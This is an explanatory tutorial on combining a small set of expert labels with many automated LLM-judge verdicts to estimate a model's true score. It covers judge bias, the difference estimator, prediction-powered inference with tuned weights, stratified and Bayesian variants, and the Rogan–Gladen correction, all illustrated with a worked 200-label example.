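# Combining expert labels and automated judgements in one estimate of model performance

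## What expert labels and judge verdicts each tell you

Model evaluation measures how well an AI system does a task. For a language model, which writes text in reply to a request, the result is often the share of outputs that a qualified person would accept. Some tasks have an answer key, but essays, medical replies and legal opinions mostly don't, so a person or an automated system has to read and rate each output.

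Expert labelling is slow. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) put the work of labelling the feedback that five models had written on 366 faulty student programs at 200 person-hours. The usual substitute is an automated judge, typically another language model with the grading instructions in its prompt. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, written for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model GPT-4.1 grades 47 school essays in ten seconds for $0.19, while a human grader without special expertise took five hours and cost $300. An evaluator therefore tends to end up with a few hundred expert ratings and many thousands of automatic ones, and wants to combine them into a single number. Statisticians have several procedures for doing this, which are needed because the two kinds of rating go wrong in different ways.

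### A running example

Suppose a model has produced a very large number of answers. An evaluator draws 10,000 at random and sends them to a judge, which passes 7,700. The evaluator then draws a separate 200 at random and sends those to both the experts and the judge.

An *expert label* is the trusted, costly rating of one output, here 1 for acceptable and 0 for not. A *judge verdict* is the cheap automatic rating, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The 200 outputs that have both form the *paired sample*:

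| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept (good) | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Experts reject (bad) | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The *true score*, θ, is the average expert label over all the outputs of interest. The evaluator wants to know θ but will never observe it directly, because that would require paying experts to label every output.

Expert labels define the true score, so that score is only as reliable as the experts' judgements. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, the clinicians agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR showed software maintainers human-written code changes that their projects had already merged, without telling them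 so, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. A different panel would produce a somewhat different true score. The procedures for combining labels and verdicts take the panel as given and estimate its average judgement.

### The experts alone

The experts accepted 140 of 200, so their estimate is 0.70. It has no systematic error: if the evaluator could repeat the random draw of 200 again and again, the estimates would average out to the true score. Any single draw will still miss by some amount. The *variance* of an estimate is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own long-run average, and for a proportion based on n independent labels it is

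θ(1 − θ) / n.

Substituting 0.70 for θ gives 0.70 × 0.30 / 200 = 0.00105. The square root, 0.032, is the *standard error*, the typical size of the estimate's error. Extending 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.70 gives a 95% *interval*, here from 0.636 to 0.764. The 95% means that over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true score, a share called the interval's *coverage*.

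An interval nearly 13 points wide is little use for distinguishing a model at 0.68 from one at 0.73. More labels would narrow it, but slowly. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving the interval's width takes 800 labels instead of 200.

### The judge alone

The judge's pass rate is 0.77. The same formula, with 10,000 in the denominator, gives a standard error of 0.004 and an interval from 0.762 to 0.778, about an eighth as wide as the experts'. This interval is valid for the share of outputs the judge would pass if it rated the entire stock, but the evaluator wants to know the share the experts would accept.

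The *judge bias* is the average judge verdict minus the true score. Judge verdicts alone can't determine it, however many there are, but the paired sample gives an estimate. Experts and the judge agreed on 162 of its 200 outputs. The judge passed 24 outputs that experts rated bad and failed 14 that they rated good, so its average verdict was too high by (24 − 14) / 200 = 0.05, or five points. (Subtracting 0.70 from 0.77 would give seven points, but that compares ratings of different outputs, which adds sampling error.) The five-point estimate is still rough, with a standard error of 0.031. The arithmetic below assumes the bias is exactly five points, to show what would follow.

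Collecting more verdicts does not reduce the judge's bias. Increasing the number from 10,000 to a million lowers the standard error to 0.0004, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of verdicts. But the extra verdicts come from the same judge, which still accepts certain kinds of bad answer, so the average converges on a number five points too high.

Running the judge again on the same outputs is no better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, many of them choices between two answers. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly (a reliability of about 0.99) but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Qwen chose the answer in its favoured position roughly 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a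 judge with no position preference. This preference differs from the judge bias defined above, but it is also systematic, and repeating the judgments did not remove it.

Adding other judges helps less than one might hope, because judges tend to make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at how three ordinary language-model judges handled the items that Jev, a judge that returns probabilities instead of text, got wrong with the most confidence. They gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent.

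Pooling the expert labels with the judge's verdicts removes very little of the judge's bias. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 expert labels, 7,840 of the 10,200 ratings are favourable, which gives 0.769, essentially the judge's own estimate. Experts supply under 2% of the ratings, so the pooled average keeps about 98% of the judge's bias. The textbook refinement, weighting each source by the inverse of its variance, does slightly worse. It suits two unbiased measurements, but here it ignores the judge's bias and counts only its tiny variance as error, so the experts' weight falls to 1.7%.

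### When experts alone beat the judge alone

Comparing a noisy source with a biased one takes a measure that counts both faults. The usual choice is the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true score, which splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias².

For the judge with a five-point bias, the mean squared error is 0.00002 + 0.0025, and its square root is 0.050. For the experts, who have no bias, the mean squared error is the variance, 0.00105, and its square root is 0.032. So in this example, 200 expert labels give a more accurate estimate than 10,000 judge verdicts.

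The tipping point follows directly. Give the judge unlimited verdicts, so that its variance vanishes and only the squared bias b² is left. The experts are more accurate as soon as θ(1 − θ) / n is smaller than b², which means as soon as

n > θ(1 − θ) / b².

If the true score is 0.70 and the judge's bias is 0.05, the threshold is (0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² = 84 expert labels. At 84 labels, the standard error of the expert estimate is five points, the same as the judge's bias. With more labels than that, the expert estimate is more accurate on average than the judge's, however many verdicts the judge gives. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so it falls to 21 labels for a ten-point bias and rises to 525 for a two-point bias.

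To use this as a rule, an evaluator must know the judge's bias, which can only be measured with expert labels. Without labels, the evaluator cannot know which side of the threshold the judge is on.

### How biased real judges are

Published validations of judges provide realistic numbers for the formula if they report the rates of yes verdicts from both the judge and the humans. Rao and Callison-Burch report these rates for three judges on two tasks, checking chemistry answers (RiceChem) and checking chatbot replies to health questions against single criteria (HealthBench). Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, used 6,853 physician-labelled HealthBench items to validate candidate judges for a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge of answers to statute-law questions with human raters, who were two of the paper's authors and not lawyers. The last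 column below gives the break-even from the formula, with the human rate as the true score.

| Judge and task | Source | Humans accept | Judge passes | Bias (points) | Break-even labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, health | Rao and Callison-Burch | 53.7% | 39.9% | −13.8 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, health | Rao and Callison-Burch | 53.7% | 53.9% | +0.2 | about 62,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, health | Rao and Callison-Burch | 53.7% | 52.2% | −1.5 | 1,105 |
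| GPT-5.6 Luna, chemistry | Rao and Callison-Burch | 59.5% | 61.7% | +2.2 | 498 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, chemistry | Rao and Callison-Burch | 59.5% | 52.6% | −6.9 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chemistry | Rao and Callison-Burch | 59.5% | 63.4% | +3.9 | 158 |
| gpt-oss-120b, health | Ren | 77% | about 73% | −3.8 | 123 |
| gpt-5, health | Ren | 77% | about 58% | nearly −19 | 5 |
| Statute-law judge | *Beyond Case Law* | 72.0% | 62.1% | −9.9 | 21 |

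In six of the nine rows, 200 expert labels would give a more accurate estimate than an unlimited number of judge verdicts. The exact fraction means little, because these rows are just the cases with usable figures. Gemini's estimated bias of +0.2 points is also uncertain. It comes from 406 items, on which Gemini made 42 false passes and 41 false fails. Even if those items were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real bias of four points in either direction.

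Gemini agreed with the physicians on only 79.6% of items but shows almost no bias, because its errors cancel. The statute-law judge agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of items but is ten points too strict, because it failed good answers on 10.8% of items and passed bad ones on only 0.9%. Bias depends on the difference between these two error rates, which an agreement rate doesn't show, yet most validations report agreement. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that, for many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of a spurious finding from raw judge scores peaks where agreement is "almost perfect".

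Average error per output, another common statistic, has the same limitation. Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 with a plain grading rubric differed from the expert score by an average of 4% of the scale on a DNA-ordering task and 13% on the school essays. This average counts overscoring and underscoring alike, so the bias can't be larger than the average error but could be zero. On German legal exam answers, *BenGER* (2026) reports a judge that missed the human reviewers' mark by 10.8 points on a typical answer. Its overall mean was only 0.01 points below theirs, so it would have been excellent for estimating one model's average score.

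None of these figures transfers safely to a new evaluation. Luna was far too strict on health replies and slightly lenient on chemistry. A judge's bias also depends on the share of bad outputs, even if its error rates stay the same. Jain and colleagues found that their judges typically passed over 96% of good feedback and caught under 25% of bad feedback. With 7.5% of the feedback bad, as in their data, a judge with exactly those rates would overstate quality by about two percentage points. For a weaker model with 30% bad outputs, the same judge would overstate it by about 20. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, warns that providers may also change a judge's underlying model without notice, and in one case the provider withdrew it in the middle of the study. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the bias from current expert labels on the outputs they are evaluating.

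### The assumption about the sample

Everything so far, and every correction built on the paired sample, assumes that the expert-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs of interest. The 10,000 outputs the judge assessed must come from the same population. A later section covers how to draw the sample, including designs that deliberately favour some outputs.

An evaluator could easily break this by accident, for example by sending the experts only outputs that the judge had passed, to save their time. In the running example, the experts would then have accepted 126 of 150, or 84%, and a thousand more labels gathered that way would still have given about 84%. METR had a similar problem in its study of code changes. Its maintainers mainly reviewed AI-written changes that had passed an automated test suite, and METR assumed that they would reject every change that failed. On that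 basis, and after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, the test suite's pass rate was 24 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR then had the maintainers review a small batch of failing changes, covering 27 software issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix, which supported the assumption. The same assumption would have been wrong in the running example, where the experts accepted 14 of the 50 outputs that the judge failed. Counting those 14 as rejections would have put the score at 0.63.

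## Correcting the judge's average with its measured errors

Based on the paired sample, the judge's bias is about five points. Subtracting this from the judge's average of 0.77 gives 0.72. Statisticians call this method the *difference estimator*. It is also the basic form of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a framework for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced PPI in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

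### The difference estimator

Write ȳ for the experts' average on the paired sample, v̄ for the judge's average on the same outputs, and V̄ for the judge's average on the large set. The estimate is

V̄ + (ȳ − v̄) = 0.77 + (0.70 − 0.75) = 0.72.

This formula has no systematic error, however bad the judge is. Let p be the share of outputs that the judge would pass if it rated the entire stock. Over repeated random draws, V̄ and v̄ both average p, and ȳ averages the true score θ, so the expression averages p + θ − p = θ. For a judge that passes everything, V̄ and v̄ are both 1, and the estimate is 1 + (0.70 − 1) = 0.70, which is the experts' figure. The cancellation requires random sampling and the same judge, with the same prompt, for both sets.

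A bad judge does cost precision. The large set and the paired sample are separate draws, so their variances add:

variance = Var(v) / N + Var(y − v) / n,

where v is a single verdict, y a single expert label, N the 10,000 outputs in the large set and n the 200 in the paired sample. The gap y − v is +1 for the 14 good outputs that the judge failed, −1 for the 24 bad ones that it passed, and 0 for the other 162. Its variance is 38/200 − 0.05² = 0.1875. The first term of the formula is then 0.00002 and the second 0.00094, which gives a standard error of 0.031 and a 95% interval from 0.659 to 0.781.

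The experts alone had a standard error of 0.032. Ten thousand verdicts have therefore achieved about as much as 20 more expert labels would have. The reason is that the gap between expert and judge varies almost as much from output to output (0.1875) as the expert label itself (0.21). Expanding the variance of the gap shows where this comes from:

Var(y − v) = Var(y) + Var(v) − 2 Cov(y, v).

The *covariance*, Cov(y, v), measures how much labels and verdicts vary together. For yes-or-no ratings it is the share of outputs that both accept, minus the product of the two acceptance rates, here 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.105. Subtracting the verdict from the label removes the variation that judge and experts share, but adds the judge's own variation. If the large set is big, the correction makes the estimate more precise than using the expert labels alone only when Var(v) is below 2 Cov(y, v), a threshold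 given in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). In the running example, Var(v) is 0.1875 and 2 Cov(y, v) is 0.21, so the judge narrowly meets this condition.

For some real judges, the variance of a verdict exceeds twice its covariance with the expert label. The lenient judges of student feedback that Jain and colleagues studied are an example. With the error rates given earlier and 7.5% of the feedback bad, the variance is 0.053 and twice the covariance is 0.029. An evaluator who applied the difference estimator to such a judge would get a standard error 16% larger than from the expert labels alone.

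### Choosing the judge's weight

The difference estimator can be rearranged as ȳ + (V̄ − v̄), or 0.70 + 0.02. In this form the experts provide the estimate and the judge provides an adjustment. The judge passed 77% of the large set but only 75% of the paired sample, which suggests that the experts happened to receive a slightly worse batch than usual. The difference estimator raises their average by the full two points. That is too much, because an output that passes is not certain to be good. The *tuned difference estimator* multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

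estimate = ȳ + λ(V̄ − v̄).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, since V̄ and v̄ have the same long-run average and the term in brackets averages out to zero. The evaluator can therefore choose λ purely to make the variance small. The variance is

Var(y) / n − 2λ Cov(y, v) / n + λ² Var(v) (1/n + 1/N).

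Plotted against λ, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero, so

−2 Cov(y, v) / n + 2λ Var(v) (1/n + 1/N) = 0,

and solving for λ gives

λ = Cov(y, v) / [Var(v) (1 + n/N)].

In the running example the weight is 0.105 / (0.1875 × 1.02) = 0.55. The estimate becomes 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.711. Putting the best weight back into the variance formula leaves

Var(y) / n − Cov(y, v)² / [n Var(v) (1 + n/N)] = 0.00105 − 0.00029 = 0.00076,

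a standard error of 0.028. The 95% interval runs from 0.657 to 0.765, about 15% narrower than the experts' own. Matching it without a judge would take about 276 expert labels, a figure known as the *effective sample size*.

The second term in that formula is never negative, so with the right weight the verdicts cannot make the estimate worse. The verdicts of a judge that passes outputs at random have zero covariance with the experts' labels and get a weight of 0. If a judge's verdicts were negatively correlated with the labels, the weight would be negative and the verdicts would still improve the estimate.

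Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) derived this weight in *PPI++* for averages and many other quantities, such as regression coefficients. They tested it on 10,000 simulated predictions, each equal to the true label plus random noise. When the noise varies as much as the labels do, the formulas above imply that the untuned estimator is no more precise than labels alone, while tuning roughly halves the variance. The tuned intervals were also clearly the narrowest in the simulation at that noise level. The tuned method behaved like the untuned one when predictions were very accurate, and like labels alone when they were very noisy.

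The evaluator has to estimate the weight, usually from the same paired sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the verdict's variance from all the verdicts (here 10,200) instead of only the paired ones (here 200), which would give a weight of 0.58 and an estimate of 0.712. Reusing the labels to estimate the weight also introduces a small bias. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) proved that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error does. A few hundred labels are usually enough to make it negligible. With a few dozen, the weight becomes noisy. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested two common remedies: restricting the weight to between 0 and 1, and *ridge regression*, which pulls it towards 0.

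*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of tuning on three sets of 414 to 494 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. It treats a random tenth of the votes as expert labels and uses GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, tuning reduced the average width of the estimator's 90% intervals from between 0.35 and 0.44 to between 0.27 and 0.30, with coverage close to 90%. But each split had only 40 to 50 expert labels, and by the ordinary formula for a proportion, those labels alone would give an interval roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The test is therefore good evidence for tuning, but not that these weak judges were worth using with so few labels.

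### From survey sampling to model evaluation

These methods predate language models. Survey statisticians have long had to combine a cheap measurement of a whole population with an expensive one of a sample. Their textbooks, such as Cochran's (1977), cover both the difference estimator and the *regression estimator*, which has a fitted weight. Research on missing data produced closely related formulas, in which an output without an expert label counts as a record with a missing value. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge both traditions and add a method that treats the source of the predictions as a black box and covers many quantities besides averages.

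Chaganty and colleagues had applied the idea to text evaluation five years earlier, under the name *control variates*, a term from computer simulation. Their automatic ratings came from metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. To test the method, they collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers. They proved that, given how strongly the labels and the metric vary together, no unbiased estimator using both has a lower worst-case variance. They also noted that the automatic ratings must cover many more outputs than the human ones, because without extra outputs V̄ and v̄ are equal and the adjustment is zero. The savings they measured were modest because of limits on what any judge can contribute.

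The 2023 framework then made the approach popular in machine learning. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, a paper published at the ICML conference in 2025, applied the tuned version to model evaluation in three settings:

- For five image classifiers on the ImageNet test, the "judge" was each classifier's own confidence in its answer. The effective sample size was about 50% larger than the number of labels.
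- For seven models that predict how mutations affect a protein, another such model supplied the cheap ratings. The tuned estimator again gained about 50%, while the untuned one did worse than the labels alone.
- For 20 language models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gain was 20% to 25%. Other judges gave between 20% and 35%.

The protein result confirms on real data that the dividing line for the untuned estimator matters. There is little reason to fix the weight at 1 when one line of arithmetic gives the better weight.

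### Splitting the outputs by verdict

The tuned estimate has a simpler derivation, which needs no covariance. Look only at the paired outputs that the judge passed: experts accepted 126 of 150, or 84%. Of those that it failed, they accepted 14 of 50, or 28%. The large set contains 77% passes and 23% fails, so the estimated share of good outputs is

0.77 × 0.84 + 0.23 × 0.28 = 0.711.

This estimate is nearly the same as the tuned one. An output has a 0.84 chance of being good if the judge passes it and a 0.28 chance if the judge fails it, a difference of 0.56. A two-point difference in pass rate therefore corresponds to 0.56 × 2, or about 1.1 points of true score. The tuned weight, 0.55, is this 0.56 divided by 1 + n/N. The two methods give exactly the same number if the evaluator takes the pass rate from all 10,200 verdicts (76.96%) instead of from the large set alone.

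Chen and colleagues show why they agree. An evaluator may replace the verdict with any function of it, f(v), and correct the result in the same way:

estimate = average of f(v) on the large set + average of y − f(v) on the paired sample.

If f is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before, but its variance changes. The variance depends mainly on how much y − f(v) varies. This variation is smallest when f(v) is the best prediction of the expert label from the verdict, which is the average label among outputs with that verdict. The difference estimator in effect predicts a label of 1 for every pass and 0 for every fail. In the running example, the better predictions are 0.84 for a pass and 0.28 for a fail.

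With only two possible verdicts, the estimator needs only two predictions of the expert label, one for each verdict, and a straight line can fit both exactly. The single weight λ sets the line's slope, and the correction sets its height. This is why Chen and colleagues could prove that, for yes-or-no labels and verdicts, the tuned estimator has the smallest possible large-sample variance among all well-behaved estimators that use only these data. In their simulations, with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, its intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the untuned version. They also compared it with methods that estimate the same quantity from the judge's error rates.

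An evaluator can improve the prediction by using other known facts about each output, such as its language or subject, along with the judge's verdict. Experts might accept 90% of the English outputs that the judge passes but only 60% of the Swahili ones. Separate averages for each language would capture this difference, provided that each group had enough labels.

### Graded scores

Many judges give a score from 1 to 5 or a probability instead of a pass or fail. The tuned estimator is still unbiased for a fixed weight, but it now fits one straight line to the average expert labels at several judge scores, and those averages may not lie on a line.

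Suppose a judge gives each score from 1 to 5 equally often, and experts accept 5% of the outputs that score 1, 2 or 3 and 90% of those that score 4 or 5. The variance of an expert label is then 0.238. The best single weight leaves a variance of 0.108 unexplained, because a straight line assumes that acceptance rises as much from 1 to 2 as from 3 to 4. Predicting each label from the average expert label at its score reduces the unexplained variance to 0.065. With a very large judged set, 100 expert labels would give about the same precision as 220 labels without the judge when using the single weight, and about 370 when using the separate averages.

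Chen and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the judge sorted outputs correctly into three categories but the gap in true quality between the top and middle categories was much larger than the judge's numbering implied. All the corrected methods kept their coverage. As that gap grew, the untuned estimator gave the widest intervals, the single weight gave slightly narrower ones, and a separate average for each category or a smooth fitted curve gave the narrowest.

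When a score can take many values, there are too few labels at each value to average them separately. One solution is to group the scores into ranges, or *strata*, and estimate the true score within each. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the difference estimator inside each stratum and weights the results by the strata's shares of the large set. This allows the judge's bias to differ between strata, for instance if the judge scores poor answers too high and excellent ones too low. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and colleagues, 2024) combines strata with tuning, giving each stratum its own tuning weight.

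More strata do not always improve the estimate, because each needs its own correction, and a correction estimated from a handful of labels is noisy. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, the estimator with five strata became better than the plain difference estimator somewhere between 100 and 150 labels. The manual page *Estimators* for GLIDE, a Python library for these methods, recommends a small number of large strata, because the usual formula for the interval may fail with many small ones.

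The other solution is to fit a curve that predicts the expert label from the judge's score. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) uses *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the judge's score rises. On the labelled outputs the curve is a staircase, and the height of each step is the average expert label of the outputs on it. The steps are in effect strata determined by the data, and the method assumes only that a higher score never means a worse output on average.

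Whether these methods beat a single weight depends on how curved the real relationship is, and sometimes it is nearly straight. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three collections of human preferences between model answers, with two judges and labels for a quarter of the items. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a share of the error from labels alone, across eight combinations of judge and target, without stratifying by score.

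| Correction | Error relative to labels alone |
|---|---|
| Straight line, fitted weight | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Isotonic staircase | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| Smooth rising curve | 0.62 to 0.94 |

The curves did no better than the straight line. Liu and colleagues also tried sampling items evenly across ten ranges of the judge's score before labelling them. With this sampling, no correction helped much, and fitting a separate weight in each range increased the error by 3% to 9%. Sampling by score range and fitting a curve use the same information, so an evaluator gains little by doing both.

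### Judges that abstain

A judge sometimes replies "unknown" or writes something that the evaluator's software cannot read as a pass or a fail. If the evaluator drops the outputs where this happens, the estimate will describe only those on which the judge reached a verdict, which may well be easier.

Splitting by verdict handles abstentions without any new theory. "Unknown" becomes a third verdict with its own acceptance rate, and the estimate is the sum over all three verdicts of

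(share of the large set with that verdict) × (share of its paired outputs that experts accept).

Hofer and colleagues call this the *chain rule estimate*, after the rule of probability it uses. They tested it on ten question-answering systems, each with 300 human labels and about 3,300 verdicts from the language model Gemini Pro. The 95% intervals averaged 0.105 wide with the human labels alone and 0.089 with the chain rule estimate. The difference estimator needs numbers, so they coded a fail as 0, "unknown" as 0.5 and a pass as 1, which gave an average width of 0.096. That result depended on the coding. When they used 0, 1 and 2 instead, even the best of the six possible assignments gave intervals 43% wider than those from the human labels alone.

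Another test replaced each abstention with a mechanical check of whether the answer matched a known correct one, so every verdict was yes or no. The chain rule and the tuned difference estimator then gave intervals of nearly equal width, 0.085 and 0.083, as expected from their equivalence.

### The Bayesian version

The title of that 2024 paper refers to how Hofer and colleagues compute their intervals. They use simulation, whereas the approach in the previous subsections derives a variance formula for each estimator by algebra. With simulation, an evaluator who invents a new estimator can get an interval for it at once.

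The method gives each unknown part of the formula a probability distribution, called the *prior* before the data come in and the *posterior* afterwards. For a proportion, Hofer and colleagues use a standard weak prior, equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. Using the judge's verdicts as a prior for the expert labels would be a different method with different risks.

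In the running example there are three unknown proportions, and the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw a value for the judge's overall pass rate from its posterior, a Beta distribution with parameters 7,700.5 and 2,300.5.
2. Draw a value for the share of passed outputs that are good, from a Beta distribution with parameters 126.5 and 24.5.
3. Draw a value for the share of failed outputs that are good, from a Beta distribution with parameters 14.5 and 36.5.
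4. Combine the three draws as in the verdict split: pass rate × first share + fail rate × second share.
5. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the results, and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining results run from about 0.66 to 0.76, almost the same interval as the tuned estimator's. Drawing the three values separately is valid only if they are independent, so the large set must not include the paired outputs.

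Hofer and colleagues tested several estimators at n = 300 on two collections. The first, Seahorse, contains human ratings of machine-written summaries in several languages. The tests used one system's summaries and two questions: whether the source supports the summary, and whether the summary captures the main ideas. The second collection covers *attributed question answering*, where a system must give an answer and a document that supports it. The tests used two systems from this collection. The judges were models trained for the task, and they returned probabilities. The table shows the average width of the 95% interval over 1,000 trials, as a percentage of the width from labels alone.

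| Method | Summaries: support | Summaries: main ideas | Answers: system 1 | Answers: system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference estimator | 87 | 97 | 91 | 86 |
| Chain rule, judge's score cut at 0.5 | 89 | 95 | 87 | 83 |
| Tuned difference estimator | 85 | 93 | 83 | 79 |
| Five strata of equal size | 84 | 93 | 78 | 71 |
| Five strata, tuned | 83 | 92 | 76 | 69 |
| Regression tree with five strata, tuned | 81 | 90 | 73 | 67 |

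Strata helped noticeably on the answers but added almost nothing to a single tuned weight on the summaries. Narrowing the interval to 71% of its original width is worthwhile, since matching that precision with labels alone would take about twice as many labels.

The improvement comes from the choice of estimator, not from the Bayesian calculation, as Hofer and colleagues acknowledge. They found that a Bayesian difference estimator gave virtually the same intervals as the ordinary one. When they recomputed some intervals with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data and needs no prior, the average width changed only in the fourth decimal place.

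The last row of the table uses a *regression tree*, an algorithm that uses the expert labels to choose where to divide the judge's scores. With at most five strata, its intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time. When Hofer and colleagues also had the procedure try trees of several sizes, from 2 strata up to 40, and keep whichever gave the narrowest interval, coverage fell to between 86% and 92%. Because this kind of search uses the same labels as the estimate, it favours divisions that fit those labels by luck, and the interval comes out narrower than the real uncertainty.

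Even the methods that passed had an easy test, because the "true value" was the average of all the human labels in the collection, including the 300 in the sample. For the question-answering systems, the sample was 300 of 1,000 labels, so its average would tend to be closer to this target than to the average of a large set of unseen outputs. By the standard adjustment for sampling from a small population, an ordinary 95% interval should cover such a target about 98% of the time. A tuned method with coverage just above 95% on this test might therefore fall below 95% on new outputs. Hofer and colleagues suggest that an evaluator with several similar tasks can avoid the problem by choosing the number of strata on some of the tasks and using it unchanged on the others.

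## Estimating the judge's error rates and solving for the true score

The difference estimator and its tuned version need only the average gap between the experts' labels and the judge's. An evaluator can instead use the paired sample to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then calculate the true score that would produce the judge's observed pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening, where a cheap test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are ill.

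### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Two rates describe the accuracy of a pass-or-fail judge. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of good outputs it passes, and its *specificity*, c, is the share of bad outputs it fails. In the paired sample, the judge passed 126 of the 140 good outputs and failed 36 of the 60 bad ones, so s is 0.90 and c is 0.60.

The judge's passes consist of good outputs that it passed correctly and bad ones that it passed by mistake:

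pass rate = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)θ.

This judge would pass 40% of outputs even if all of them were bad. Each extra point of true score then raises its pass rate by s + c − 1, which is half a point. This slope is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

θ = (pass rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.77 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.74.

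Its variance has one term for each estimated rate. With n₁ = 140 good and n₀ = 60 bad outputs in the paired sample, it is

variance = [V̄(1 − V̄)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/n₀] / J².

The three terms in the brackets are 0.00002, 0.00035 and 0.00027. The square root of their sum is 0.025, and dividing by J doubles it to 0.051. The 95% interval runs from 0.641 to 0.839, over 50% wider than the interval from the 200 expert labels alone. About 80 expert labels without a judge would have given an equally narrow interval, so an evaluator who had to use this formula would do better to ignore the judge's 10,000 verdicts and use only the 200 expert labels.

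### Why dividing by J costs so much

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator, and real judges can have a J well below 0.5. The lenient judges of student feedback that Jain and colleagues studied had a J of about 0.2, which multiplies errors by five. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that high accuracy does not guarantee a large J. If 90% of the outputs are good, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but its J is 0, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

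A little algebra shows where the precision goes. On the paired sample the pass-rate equation holds exactly, so v̄ = (1 − c) + Jȳ. Using it to eliminate c from the estimator leaves

estimate = ȳ + (V̄ − v̄)/J = 0.70 + 0.02/0.50 = 0.74.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is the tuned difference estimator with the weight set to 1/J, which is 2 here, whereas the best weight was 0.55. The judge's pass rate was two points higher on the large set than on the paired sample. The estimator treats that whole gap as the effect of a true score four points higher, although part of the gap is sampling error.

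The same form explains why, as Chen and colleagues proved for large samples, the plain difference estimator never has higher variance than Rogan–Gladen. The variance is a U-shaped function of the weight, and its minimum is at a weight of 1 or less. The difference estimator uses a weight of exactly 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is never below 1. The two variances are equal only if the judge makes no mistakes.

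Rogan–Gladen can still beat the expert labels alone if the judge is good enough. The formulas above imply that, with unlimited verdicts, it does so when the squared correlation between labels and verdicts is more than one half. In the running example it is 0.28. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out the equivalent condition for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both must be at least about 85% if the true score is 0.5, and about 93% if it is 0.9. None of the seven judges they measured against human votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, so whether a judge is good enough also depends on the task.

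### Intervals and impossible answers

With few labels, the simple variance formula can fail badly. If the judge passed all eight good outputs in a small sample, the formula would treat the judge's sensitivity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the large set. It also shifts the centre slightly. In the running example, the interval is 0.642 to 0.844, almost the same as before, because the adjustment matters little with 200 labels.

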